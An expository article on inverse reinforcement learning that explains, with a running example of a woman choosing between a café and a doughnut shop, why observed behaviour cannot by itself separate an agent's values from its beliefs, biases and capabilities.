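# Inferring the preferences of biased and suboptimal agents: why behaviour does not separate capabilities from values

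## Policies, rewards and planners

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, which is a numerical score, and searches by trial and error for behaviour that maximises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward that would explain it. Control engineers reached the same problem earlier and call it inverse optimal control. An observer can infer a fair amount about what an agent wants if they can safely assume that it chooses well. They can infer much less if the agent may be ignorant, biased or limited, and human beings are all three.

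Take a woman who, on her lunch break, walks past a vegetarian café and into a doughnut shop. She may simply prefer doughnuts. She may prefer the café but believe, wrongly, that it is shut. Or she may have known that it was open, meant to eat there, and given in to the smell of frying. If she prefers doughnuts, the walk expresses her values, meaning what she wants from lunch. If she thinks the café is shut, her values point to the café and a false belief sends her past it. If she gives in, her values and her beliefs both point to the café, and what fails is her capability, the capacity to turn wants and beliefs into the right action. Someone watching from across the road sees the same walk each time. The scene simplifies one from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, where a simulated pedestrian sets out for a vegetarian café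 and ends up eating doughnuts. (In their version the false beliefs concern other shops on the map.)

### The decision problem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process without a reward, which consists of states, actions and a transition function. A state describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what happens next, such as that it is noon, the agent is outside the café and the café is open. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as going in or walking on. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. Walking on leads for certain to the door of the doughnut shop, while going into the café on a busy day might lead to a table with probability 0.8 and back to the pavement with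 probability 0.2. The requirement that a state include everything relevant is less restrictive than it looks, because the state can always include the whole history so far.

A policy is the rule that says what the agent does, or with what probability, in every state it can be in. "Café if it is raining, doughnuts otherwise" is a policy. It covers rainy days even if no one has ever watched the agent in the rain, so a record of behaviour is only a sample from a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the entire policy, so any remaining ambiguity cannot come from a shortage of data.

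A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action and represents what the agent values. For example, lunch at the café might be worth 10 to the agent and doughnuts 4. Economists call this function utility, while control theorists use its negative and call it cost.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The common way to express this is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, doughnuts worth 4 that are one step further down the road count for 3.6 now. Adding up the discounted rewards that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect from a state $s$ gives the value of that policy there:

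$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

"Value" in this technical sense is a number assigned to a policy or an action. It depends on the agent's values in the everyday sense, its environment, and what it does later.

A constant discount factor makes for consistent plans, since a day's wait reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whether the day is tomorrow or a month off. Evans and colleagues model temptation with a hyperbolic curve instead, for example one that divides a reward by $1+d$, where $d$ is the delay in days. \$100 now then counts for 100 and \$110 tomorrow for 55, so the agent takes the \$100. If the same choice is 30 days away, the agent compares 100/31, or 3.23, with 110/32, or 3.44, and prefers to wait for the \$110. When the thirtieth day arrives, it switches to the \$100. Such a curve is a little awkward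 to classify, because impatience could be part of what a person values, but making plans and abandoning them looks like a defect. Evans and colleagues class it as a deviation from optimality.

Regret measures how much an agent loses by not following the best policy. Writing $V_R^*(s)$ for the value of the best policy, the regret of $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s).$$

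Regret depends on the reward function. If the café is worth 10, doughnuts are worth 4 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the woman who walks past the café to the doughnuts gets 3.6 when she could have had 10, so her regret is 6.4. If the two rewards are swapped, the same walk earns 9, the café would earn 4, and her regret is zero. We therefore can't tell how bad a mistake her walk was without assuming what she wanted.

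### What the planner contains

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for what connects an agent's wants to its behaviour. A planner is a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function. A human planner returns a different policy, and whatever causes the difference is part of the planner. Explaining a policy therefore requires both a planner and a reward function. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function. The three readings of the lunch break are three compatible pairs.

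| Reading of the walk | Café lunch | Doughnuts | Planner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers doughnuts | 4 | 10 | True beliefs, best action | 0 |
| She thinks the café is shut | 10 | 4 | False belief, best action given that belief | 6.4 |
| She gives in to temptation | 10 | 4 | True beliefs, but the smell overrides the plan | 6.4 |

She may also both prefer doughnuts and wrongly believe the café is shut. In that case her mistake doesn't change what she does, so it can't be inferred from her behaviour.

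A planner specifies what an agent would do under any reward function, including those it does not have. Knowing the woman's planner means knowing what she would do if she loved café food, if she loved doughnuts, and if she cared only about getting back to her desk. We observe only the planner's output for her actual reward function, and we do not observe that reward function. If she is convinced that the café is shut, she walks on whether her rewards are 10 and 4 or 4 and 10. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy.

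The planner combines beliefs, capability and biases, which makes the problem easier to state but obscures much of it. One task is to separate the planner from the reward, which in the table means distinguishing the woman who prefers doughnuts from the two who would rather be in the café. Another is to separate the planner's components, so as to distinguish a misinformed woman from a weak-willed one when both want the same lunch. Evans and colleagues do this explicitly by representing an agent with five quantities: a utility function, a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, a setting for whether the agent discounts hyperbolically and foresees that it will, the steepness of the discounting, and the amount of random noise in its choices. The utility function is the reward, and the other four make up the planner.

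### The Boltzmann model

Inference cannot start until the observer assumes some planner, or at least a family of them, and this assumption is the behavioural model. The most widely used one supposes that the agent tends towards better actions without always taking the best. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, that is, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent then chooses with probability

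$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a')\right)}.$$

This is Boltzmann rationality, also called the softmax or logit rule. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect maximisation. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the agent picks the better one with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73, when $\beta = 1$, and with probability 0.993 when $\beta = 5$. The choice probabilities depend only on the differences in value multiplied by $\beta$, so an agent with half the value differences and twice the $\beta$ behaves identically.

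An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer rewards from choices. Suppose an observer of the lunch break assumes $\beta = 1$ and thinks it equally likely beforehand that the rewards are 10 for the café and 4 for doughnuts or the other way round. If the agent loves the café, the probability that she walks on is about 0.0017. If she loves doughnuts, it is 0.993. After a single walk the odds are about 600 to 1 that she prefers doughnuts, and in two of the three readings that conclusion is false. The arithmetic is correct, but the model allows only random error. A false belief or a temptation pushes the agent the same way every day, so watching more lunches would make the observer even more confident.

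The noise in an agent's choices can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) derive the Boltzmann formula for an agent that makes no errors. In the econometric version, each action carries an extra reward that the agent knows and the observer does not, such as a sudden craving. If these private rewards follow the extreme value distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve, a perfect maximiser looks to the observer exactly like a Boltzmann chooser. In machine learning, the same probabilities come from a model whose agent gets a direct bonus for randomising. So when someone takes the lower-valued of two actions 27 per cent of the time, she may be making mistakes on those occasions, or she may never make mistakes and have wanted something else on those occasions, and the choice probabilities are the same either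 way.

### Where the inverse problem came from

Economists met the problem first, in the theory of consumer demand. Paul Samuelson set out his theory of revealed preference in 1938 and 1948. Its principle is that a consumer who chooses one bundle of goods when she could have had another reveals that she prefers it (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Samuelson's weak axiom says that if she has revealed a preference for doughnuts over the café lunch, she should not reveal the opposite on another occasion. This tests only whether her choices are consistent. A woman who mistakenly believes every day that the café is shut passes the test, because she never chooses the café.

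In control theory, a policy or control law is the rule that steers a machine or process. *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1963) took an optimal policy as given, looked for the criterion or criteria that would lead to it, and found methods for some simple cases. *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) posed the general problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal, since there may be several. It gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs, including explicit conditions for a control law to be optimal for at least one such cost.

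Econometricians returned to the question in the 1980s, studying people who make a sequence of decisions while facing an uncertain future. John Rust's 1987 work extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to such sequences. In this approach, which became known as structural estimation, the economist assumes that an agent maximises expected reward and looks for the rewards and beliefs that best fit the recorded choices. Separately, in machine learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 to build agents whose designers cannot write down a suitable reward by hand. In a survey, Rawat and Rust find that the two literatures have converged on much the same mathematics, though economists mostly want to evaluate changes in the environment and machine-learning researchers mostly want to train agents from demonstrations.

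Samuelson's consumer, Kalman's controller and Rust's decision maker all maximise something. Researchers in these traditions fixed the planner in advance and solved for the reward.

### Why anyone wants the reward

A policy is enough to reproduce what an agent does, and some methods copy policies directly. One reason to learn the reward as well is to do better than the agent. A system that knows the woman values the café at 10 can go in when it is open, even if a copy of her policy would walk past as she does. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a research programme on this division between learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. Demonstrations require a person who already knows how to act nearly optimally, and copying them does not usually lead to performance far above the human level. Evaluating an outcome is often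 easier than producing it, so a reward learned from such evaluations can guide an agent to solutions that its user could not have demonstrated. A reward can also be much simpler to specify than a policy. In chess the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whereas a policy has to specify a move in every position.

Another reason is prediction. A policy learned in one environment may be of little use when the environment changes, while a reward and a planner together let the observer work out a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Danish car taxes, which have long been among the highest in the world and have varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and simulated the alternatives. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol makes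 most citizens better off, raises revenue and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. Such simulations depend on recovering the right reward and on people continuing to plan as the model assumes. In the lunch example, suppose the café puts up a large sign saying it is open. The woman who thought it was shut now goes in, and the other two walk on as before. The three pairs fit every lunch so far but do not all give the same prediction for the next one, and the predictions differ even between two pairs with the same reward.

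The last reason is to serve the agent's interests. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which infers how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They report that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. A wrong split between planner and reward does the most harm when the aim is to help, and accurate predictions do not prevent that harm. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that predicts this person's smoking perfectly may still misrepresent what they value, and a helper that relied on it would keep supplying cigarettes. The woman at lunch needs no help if she likes doughnuts. If she thinks the café is shut, someone should tell her that it is open. If the smell draws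 her in, information will not help, but she might welcome a longer route that avoids the shop.

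## What stays ambiguous when the agent is rational

Suppose the woman at lunch has no false beliefs and no weakness for the smell of frying, and the observer knows this. Her planner is then perfectly rational, and only her reward function is unknown. Her behaviour still does not determine it, because different rewards can make the same choices optimal. This ambiguity was identified earlier than the one Armstrong and Mindermann described and is much better understood. For the standard models, mathematicians can specify exactly which reward functions fit a policy and what extra information would narrow the set.

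### Units and experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One, representational ambiguity, arises because many reward functions express the same preferences in different units. Adding 5 to the reward in every state doesn't change the best behaviour, because the agent receives the extra 5 whatever it does. Doubling every reward only changes the units. Amin and Singh prove that $R$ and $\alpha R + c$, for any positive $\alpha$ and any constant $c$, have the same optimal policies in every environment. No experiment can distinguish these reward functions, but it is enough to agree on a scale, for example by giving the worst state 0 and the best state 1, so that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

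A constant reward function has no best or worst state, and is a harder problem. Every policy is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything, so no series of experiments can rule out that the woman is such an agent and merely happens to eat lunch. Amin and Singh define a method as successful if it recovers every non-constant reward, whatever it returns for an indifferent agent. That seems reasonable for people and mice, but it means the observer assumes that the agent cares about something rather than learning this from behaviour.

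Experimental ambiguity arises when reward functions that express different preferences lead to the same behaviour in the given environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square $x$ from wherever it starts. It may value only $x$, or it may also value another square, $y$, but less. If the experimenter moves the walls so that $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ only 4, and the agent now goes to $y$ and stays there, then $x$ cannot be the only square it values. With a discount factor of 0.9, $y$ must be worth at least $0.9^7$, or 48 per cent, of what $x$ is worth.

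### Kalman's problem in one variable

The control problem that Kalman posed is small enough to solve by hand if the machine has a single variable. Let $x$ be its distance from a target and $u$ the correction that the controller applies, with

$$\dot{x} = ax + u, \qquad u = -kx.$$

The number $a$ describes what the machine does unattended (if $a$ is positive, the error grows), and $k$ describes how hard the controller pushes back. The observer knows both, assumes that the controller minimises the total cost of error and effort,

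$$\int_0^\infty \left(qx^2 + ru^2\right)dt,$$

and wants to find the weights $q$ and $r$.

The lowest cost achievable from $x$ has the form $px^2$ for some number $p$. Under the best control, the cost incurred at each moment exactly balances the fall in the cost still to come, so that

$$0 = \min_u \left[\,qx^2 + ru^2 + 2px(ax+u)\,\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u = -(p/r)x$, so $k = p/r$. Putting $p = rk$ and $u = -kx$ back into the equation and dividing by $x^2$ leaves $q + rk^2 + 2rk(a-k) = 0$, or

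$$\frac{q}{r} = k^2 - 2ak.$$

With $a = 1$ and $k = 3$, the ratio of the weights is 3, so weights of 3 and 1 fit the controller, and so do 300 and 100. The observer can recover only the ratio. Since the missing scale is just a choice of units, the ambiguity affects only how the preferences are represented.

With $k = 1.5$ the error still dies away, because $\dot{x} = -0.5x$, but the ratio is −0.75. The cost would have to reward being off target, so no ordinary cost of this form explains the controller's behaviour. The same is true of every $k$ between 1 and 2. These controllers are stable, but their gain is too low to be optimal. Kalman's central theorem covers the general case. A stable control law is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at all frequencies. The return difference comes from classical feedback theory, which treated feedback as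 a way to reduce the effect of variations in a machine's components. In the one-variable problem its square at frequency $\omega$ is $(\omega^2 + (k-a)^2)/(\omega^2 + a^2)$, which is at least one exactly when $k^2 - 2ak$ is not negative.

So rationality is a testable assumption as long as the observer allows only a narrow class of costs. An observer who finds $k = 1.5$ can conclude that the controller is not optimal, or can allow other costs. But if any cost is allowed, the assumption can't be tested. The cost $(u + 1.5x)^2$ is zero whenever $u = -1.5x$, so it makes this controller optimal, and a similar cost would make any other control law optimal.

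In systems with several variables, the weights become matrices, and behaviour can leave more than their scale undetermined. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) considers the case where the observer already knows the cost of control effort. Finding the remaining costs is still an ill-posed problem in general, but they are unique under further conditions, including that the controller can steer the system to any state.

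### Moving rewards through time

When an agent makes a sequence of choices, the observer also can't see at which step the reward arrives. Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential-based reward shaping replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when it enters a state and loses $\Phi(s')$ one step later, which is the same amount after discounting. Over the whole future, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts.

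Suppose the rational woman values the café at 10 and doughnuts at 4, with $\gamma = 0.9$. She goes into the café, because walking on to the doughnut shop is worth only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Now suppose the door of the doughnut shop has a potential of 12 and every other state has a potential of zero. Walking on then gives an immediate reward of 10.8, and eating doughnuts gives 4 − 12 = −8. With the second reward discounted, the total is still 10.8 + 0.9 × (−8) = 3.6, so she still chooses the café. An observer who inferred the second reward function would predict her choices perfectly but wrongly believe that she loves walking to the doughnut shop and hates doughnuts.

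The difference shows when the dynamics change. Suppose roadworks divert the pavement, so that walking on leads straight back to the office. Under the original rewards, walking on is now worth nothing and she eats at the café. If the observer has recorded 10.8 as the reward for the act of walking on, he will predict that she passes the café and goes back to work hungry, because the deduction that offset the 10.8 applies only at a door she no longer reaches.

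The shaping theorem holds in every environment, provided the bonus is attached to the actual transition. If the observer had attached the 10.8 to arriving at the door, it would have disappeared with the diversion. But behaviour in one environment determines only an action's average reward over the states it leads to, and that average depends on that environment's transition probabilities. For this reason, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state, and they find structure in the ambiguity that earlier analyses had missed.

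Some predictions hold despite this ambiguity. Suppose the café raises its price, and the observer knows how much the increase matters to her on the same scale as the rewards. Every shaped version of her reward function then gives the same forecast, because the same amount is subtracted from each and the shaping terms still cancel. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who identify classes of such predictions.

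### The log-policy reward

A perfectly rational agent reveals which action is best but not by how much. An agent that randomises reveals more, because the Boltzmann model implies

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\left(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\right).$$

If the woman goes into the café on 90 days out of 100 and $\beta = 1$, going in is worth about 2.2 ($\log 9$) more to her than walking on. The observer still doesn't know how much of that difference comes from the action itself and how much from what follows it.

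Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what this leaves open. They use the version of the model with the bonus for randomising, in which the agent is rational by its own lights. They prove that a reward function produces the policy $\pi$ if and only if it has the form

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

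where $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $v$ can be any function of the state. Whichever $v$ the observer picks turns out to be the agent's value function under the resulting reward. The last two terms are reward shaping again, with $-v$ as the potential.

Setting $v$ to zero and $\beta$ to 1 gives $R(s,a) = \log\pi(a \mid s)$, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. For the woman, the café has a reward of $\log 0.9$, or −0.105, and walking on has a reward of $\log 0.1$, or −2.303. The average of these rewards, weighted by how often she takes each action, is negative, and the bonus for randomising cancels it exactly. Every state therefore has a value of zero, so future states don't affect her choice. The Boltzmann formula exponentiates the logarithms and returns the original probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent.

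The same recipe fits any policy that gives every action some probability, however foolish. Like the cost $(u + 1.5x)^2$, the resulting log-policy reward rewards the agent for doing what it does. It is also useless for prediction, because every state remains worth zero wherever the actions lead. It therefore implies that the woman will behave exactly the same way after the roadworks or any other change to the dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make something close to this assumption by treating the demonstrator as short-sighted.

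### Counting the unknowns

An observer needs outside information because a policy provides far fewer numbers than there are unknowns. Suppose there are two states and two actions, with $\beta$ set to 1. The unknowns are the discount factor, four rewards (one for each combination of state and action), and four transition probabilities (the chance that each combination leads to the first state rather than the second). For these nine unknowns, the observer sees only two numbers, the probability of the first action in each state. With ten states and three actions, there are 301 unknowns and 20 observed probabilities.

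Economists usually shorten the list of unknowns by assuming a discount factor and assuming that the agent's beliefs about the transitions match the true frequencies. The second assumption rules out mistaken beliefs. In the small example, four rewards must then be inferred from two probabilities. This leaves two numbers free, the values of $v$ in the two states, as in Cao and colleagues' formula. In general, one number per state remains undetermined.

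### Anchors and new environments

One remedy is to restrict the reward to a formula with few parameters. Another is to supply the missing number for each state by assuming the reward of one action there, called the anchor action. In this model, the value of a state equals the value of any action in it minus the logarithm of that action's probability (with $\beta = 1$). Applying this to the anchor action gives one equation per state, and together these equations determine the value function. The observer can then calculate all the other rewards.

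Rawat and Rust describe an application by Lee and colleagues (2026) to people who read serialised fiction chapter by chapter. The anchor is quitting, which is assigned a value of zero and ends the process. Suppose a reader goes on to the next chapter 90 per cent of the time, in a serial that continues indefinitely and with $\gamma = 0.9$. If quitting is worth 0, being in the middle of the serial is worth $-\log 0.1$, or 2.303, and a chapter must be worth 0.125. But if the reader hates to leave a story unfinished and quitting is really worth −2, the same 90 per cent implies that a chapter is worth −0.075, so the reader does not enjoy the chapters and reads on to avoid the pain of stopping.

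| Reader | Quitting | One chapter | Reads on, no end in sight | Reads on, next chapter is the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the story | 0 | 0.125 | 90% | 53% |
| Hates to stop halfway | −2 | −0.075 | 90% | 87% |

A wrong anchor is therefore undetectable in the original data, because both reward functions fit that data perfectly. The last column shows where they differ. If the publisher announces that the next chapter will be the last, after which the story ends with no penalty for the reader, the first reader has much less to look forward to, while the second can still avoid a painful exit by reading it.

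The last column also suggests how to do without the anchor. An observer who sees the reader in both situations can solve two equations for the two unknown rewards. Cao and colleagues prove a general result for an observer who sees the policy for the same reward function under two sufficiently different transition laws or, in suitable cases, two discount factors. Either the reward is identified up to a constant, or no reward fits both policies and the model is wrong. "Sufficiently different" means, roughly, that the actions have varied enough effects for the resulting linear equations to determine the value function. If they only barely determine it, small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. A known deadline can sometimes replace the second environment, since the agent's behaviour changes as the deadline approaches while its reward function stays the same.

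Amin and Singh show how an experimenter with complete control over the environment could measure the preferences of an agent that never randomises. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs at once, and eliminates the losers until only the best state is left, then finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. For $d$ states and a precision of $\varepsilon$, the number of experiments grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about twenty experiments would be enough.

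Nobody has that much control over the surroundings of a person or a mouse. Amin and Singh therefore also simulated an experimenter who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square is worth 10 to the agent, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the inferred value of any square averaged more than 5, over half the range of the rewards, even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried. This happened even though the agent was perfectly rational and the experimenter could see its whole policy.

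All of these remedies assume that the observer knows the planner. Amin and Singh's agent never errs, and Cao and colleagues' agent randomises in a known way to a known degree. Suppose the reader of the serial gets a reward of 0.125 from each chapter, but reads from habit and pays no attention to how many are left. The reader goes on 90 per cent of the time in both situations. An observer who solves the two equations gets a unique answer, −2.303 for quitting and −0.105 for a chapter, which is the log-policy reward again. The second environment has removed the ambiguity, but the observer wrongly concludes that the reader dislikes the story.

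## Why behaviour alone cannot separate planner from reward

The observer of the habitual reader went wrong by assuming a planner that the reader did not have. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the observer cannot fix this by assuming no particular planner and inferring the planner and the reward function together from the same behaviour, because every possible reward function fits that behaviour equally well. The proof takes one line, so the premises and the result's implications for someone who wants to help the agent are more interesting.

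### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, and so can already predict every action. They consider deterministic policies, which pick exactly one action in each state, and rewards between −1 and 1. They chose this setting for convenience, and a deterministic policy can still imitate randomness.

The premises assume almost nothing about the planner, which can be any function from reward functions to policies. It may maximise the reward, minimise it, maximise it only some of the time, or ignore it. Every planner-reward pair $(p,R)$ compatible with the policy is admissible, however implausible.

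For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$ (Theorem 1). To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

The second part of the theorem is that any planner that returns $\pi$ for at least one reward function forms an admissible pair with that function. So the policy rules out planners that could never produce it, but it doesn't rule out any reward function. For example, if a woman sometimes eats at the café, her planner can't be one that leads to doughnuts under every reward function.

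### Three accounts of the same lunches

Suppose her policy is to eat at the café when it rains and eat doughnuts when it is dry, and that her choice does not affect the weather. There are two states and two actions. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. For this policy, the pairs are as follows.

| Weather and lunch | Does she do it? | Zero reward | $R_\pi$ | $-R_\pi$ |
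|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, café | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rain, doughnuts | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, café | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, doughnuts | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Planner that goes with it** | | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy |

The indifferent planner, the one from the proof, returns her policy for every reward function, including one that is zero everywhere. On this account, she has no preferences, and her lunch choices are a sort of reflex.

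The greedy planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner, $R_\pi$, gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. In the rain the café earns 1 and doughnuts earn 0, so the planner picks the café, and on dry days it picks doughnuts for the same reason. On this account she gets exactly what she wants every day. ($R_\pi$ is a close relative of the log-policy reward, for an agent that never randomises.)

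The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and $-R_\pi$ gives −1 for doing what the policy prescribes. In the rain the café earns −1 and doughnuts earn 0, so this planner picks the café too. Under this account she hates every lunch she eats, and each day she gets 1 less than the other option would have given her. With a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to a regret of 10, compared with zero under the other two accounts.

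All three pairs are degenerate. An observer can build them from the policy without knowing anything about lunch, and the same method works for a chess player or a mouse. Negating both the planner and the reward also preserves the policy when the pair is not degenerate. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so that $-p(-R) = p(R)$. Suppose the sensible account of this woman is that she prefers the café but is too lazy to queue there on dry days, when it is crowded. Another account fits equally well, in which all her preferences are reversed and her planner responds to each of them in exactly the wrong way.

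### What the ambiguity can cost a helper

A helper who can't tell which reward function is right can't find a course of action that does reasonably well under all of them. This follows from a theorem about faulty sensors in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper describes a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then gives the highest possible reading. Staying in the shower turns out badly if that reading is false, and baking cakes instead turns out badly if the cake readings are the false ones and the shower really is that good. Without some assumption about which readings to trust, the robot has no way to decide.

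Armstrong and Mindermann carry this over to behaviour. An ideal planner's policy would be good evidence about the reward, and an unknown planner distorts that evidence much as a fault distorts a sensor reading. In their notation the bound is

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)(s) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)(s),$$

where $\pi$ is now the helper's policy. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which the regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

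The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Everitt and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1 and pair $R$ with $1-R$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the partner of $R$ is $-R$. Changing the sign of the reward changes the sign of every policy's value, so the best policy for $-R$ is the worst one for $R$, and

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}.$$

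The right-hand side is the regret of the worst policy for $R$, which does not depend on what the helper does. A helper can therefore lower its regret under $R$ only by raising its regret under $-R$ by the same amount, and at least one of the two regrets must be at least half their sum. Choosing the $R$ that maximizes the right-hand side gives the bound.

The smallest example is a choice between two lunches, with one state and two actions. The most a helper can lose is 2, by bringing the lunch worth −1 when the other was worth 1, so the theorem implies a worst-case loss of at least 1.

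| What the helper brings | Regret if café = 1, doughnuts = −1 | Regret if café = −1, doughnuts = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the café lunch | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The café lunch with probability 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Whatever a coin toss decides | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each pair of regrets adds up to 2, and only the coin toss reaches the bound. Everitt and colleagues allow randomised policies. If the helper has to pick one lunch, as under Armstrong and Mindermann's restriction to deterministic policies, the worst-case regret is 2.

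Knowing her policy doesn't improve any of these figures. By Theorem 1, both reward functions in the table remain admissible after the observer has learned everything she would ever do, so no helper, even one who copies her, can guarantee a better result than a coin toss does. But this bound covers only the worst case, and a helper with good reason to think that one of the two reward functions is much more likely can expect to do far better.

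### Why more environments do not help

Amin and Singh, and Cao and colleagues, showed that an observer who knows the planner can resolve much of the ambiguity about the reward by watching the agent in new environments. This no longer works well in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where, as Skalse and Abate describe it, the observer has to learn both the reward function and the behavioural model from a single stream of data.

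One reason for the difference is that the policy already covers the other environments. A state can include whether there are roadworks, whether the café has a sign outside and what it charges. An experimenter who puts up a sign learns what the woman does in a state with a sign, which the observer in the theorem already knows. Experiments help someone who has seen only part of a policy by revealing the rest of it, but they can't reveal anything more.

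The other reason is that the planner can account for any difference in behaviour between environments. Suppose she walks past the café every day until it puts up a large sign saying that it is open, and from then on she goes in. The natural explanation is that she always preferred the café but thought it was shut, so the sign corrected her mistake. Her behaviour fits equally well with the explanation that she prefers doughnuts, knew all along that the café was open, and can't help obeying large signs, so the sign made her choose wrongly.

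*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) makes the same point in a different notation, where a planner takes a description of the world $w$ and a reward function $r$ as inputs. If the true planner is $D$ and the true reward function is $r^*$, let $D'(w,r) = D(w,r^*)$ for every $r$. This $D'$ responds to every change in the world exactly as the real person does and ignores changes in the reward function, so observing the person in more worlds cannot rule it out. Observing several tasks with different rewards does not remove the ambiguity either, because an observer could still infer that the demonstrator is minimising the negative of the true reward, which predicts the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly.

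New environments do become informative if the observer considers only a short list of planners. Suppose the list contains only "rational with true beliefs" and "rational but thinks the café is shut unless a sign corrects her". A woman who starts going in when the sign appears must then prefer the café. This conclusion depends on whoever wrote the list having left out the sign-obeying planner, which would also fit her behaviour.

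### Hume's gap between is and ought

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought gap. The philosopher David Hume held that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is without a further assumption. In their comparison, behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the further assumption is about the planner.

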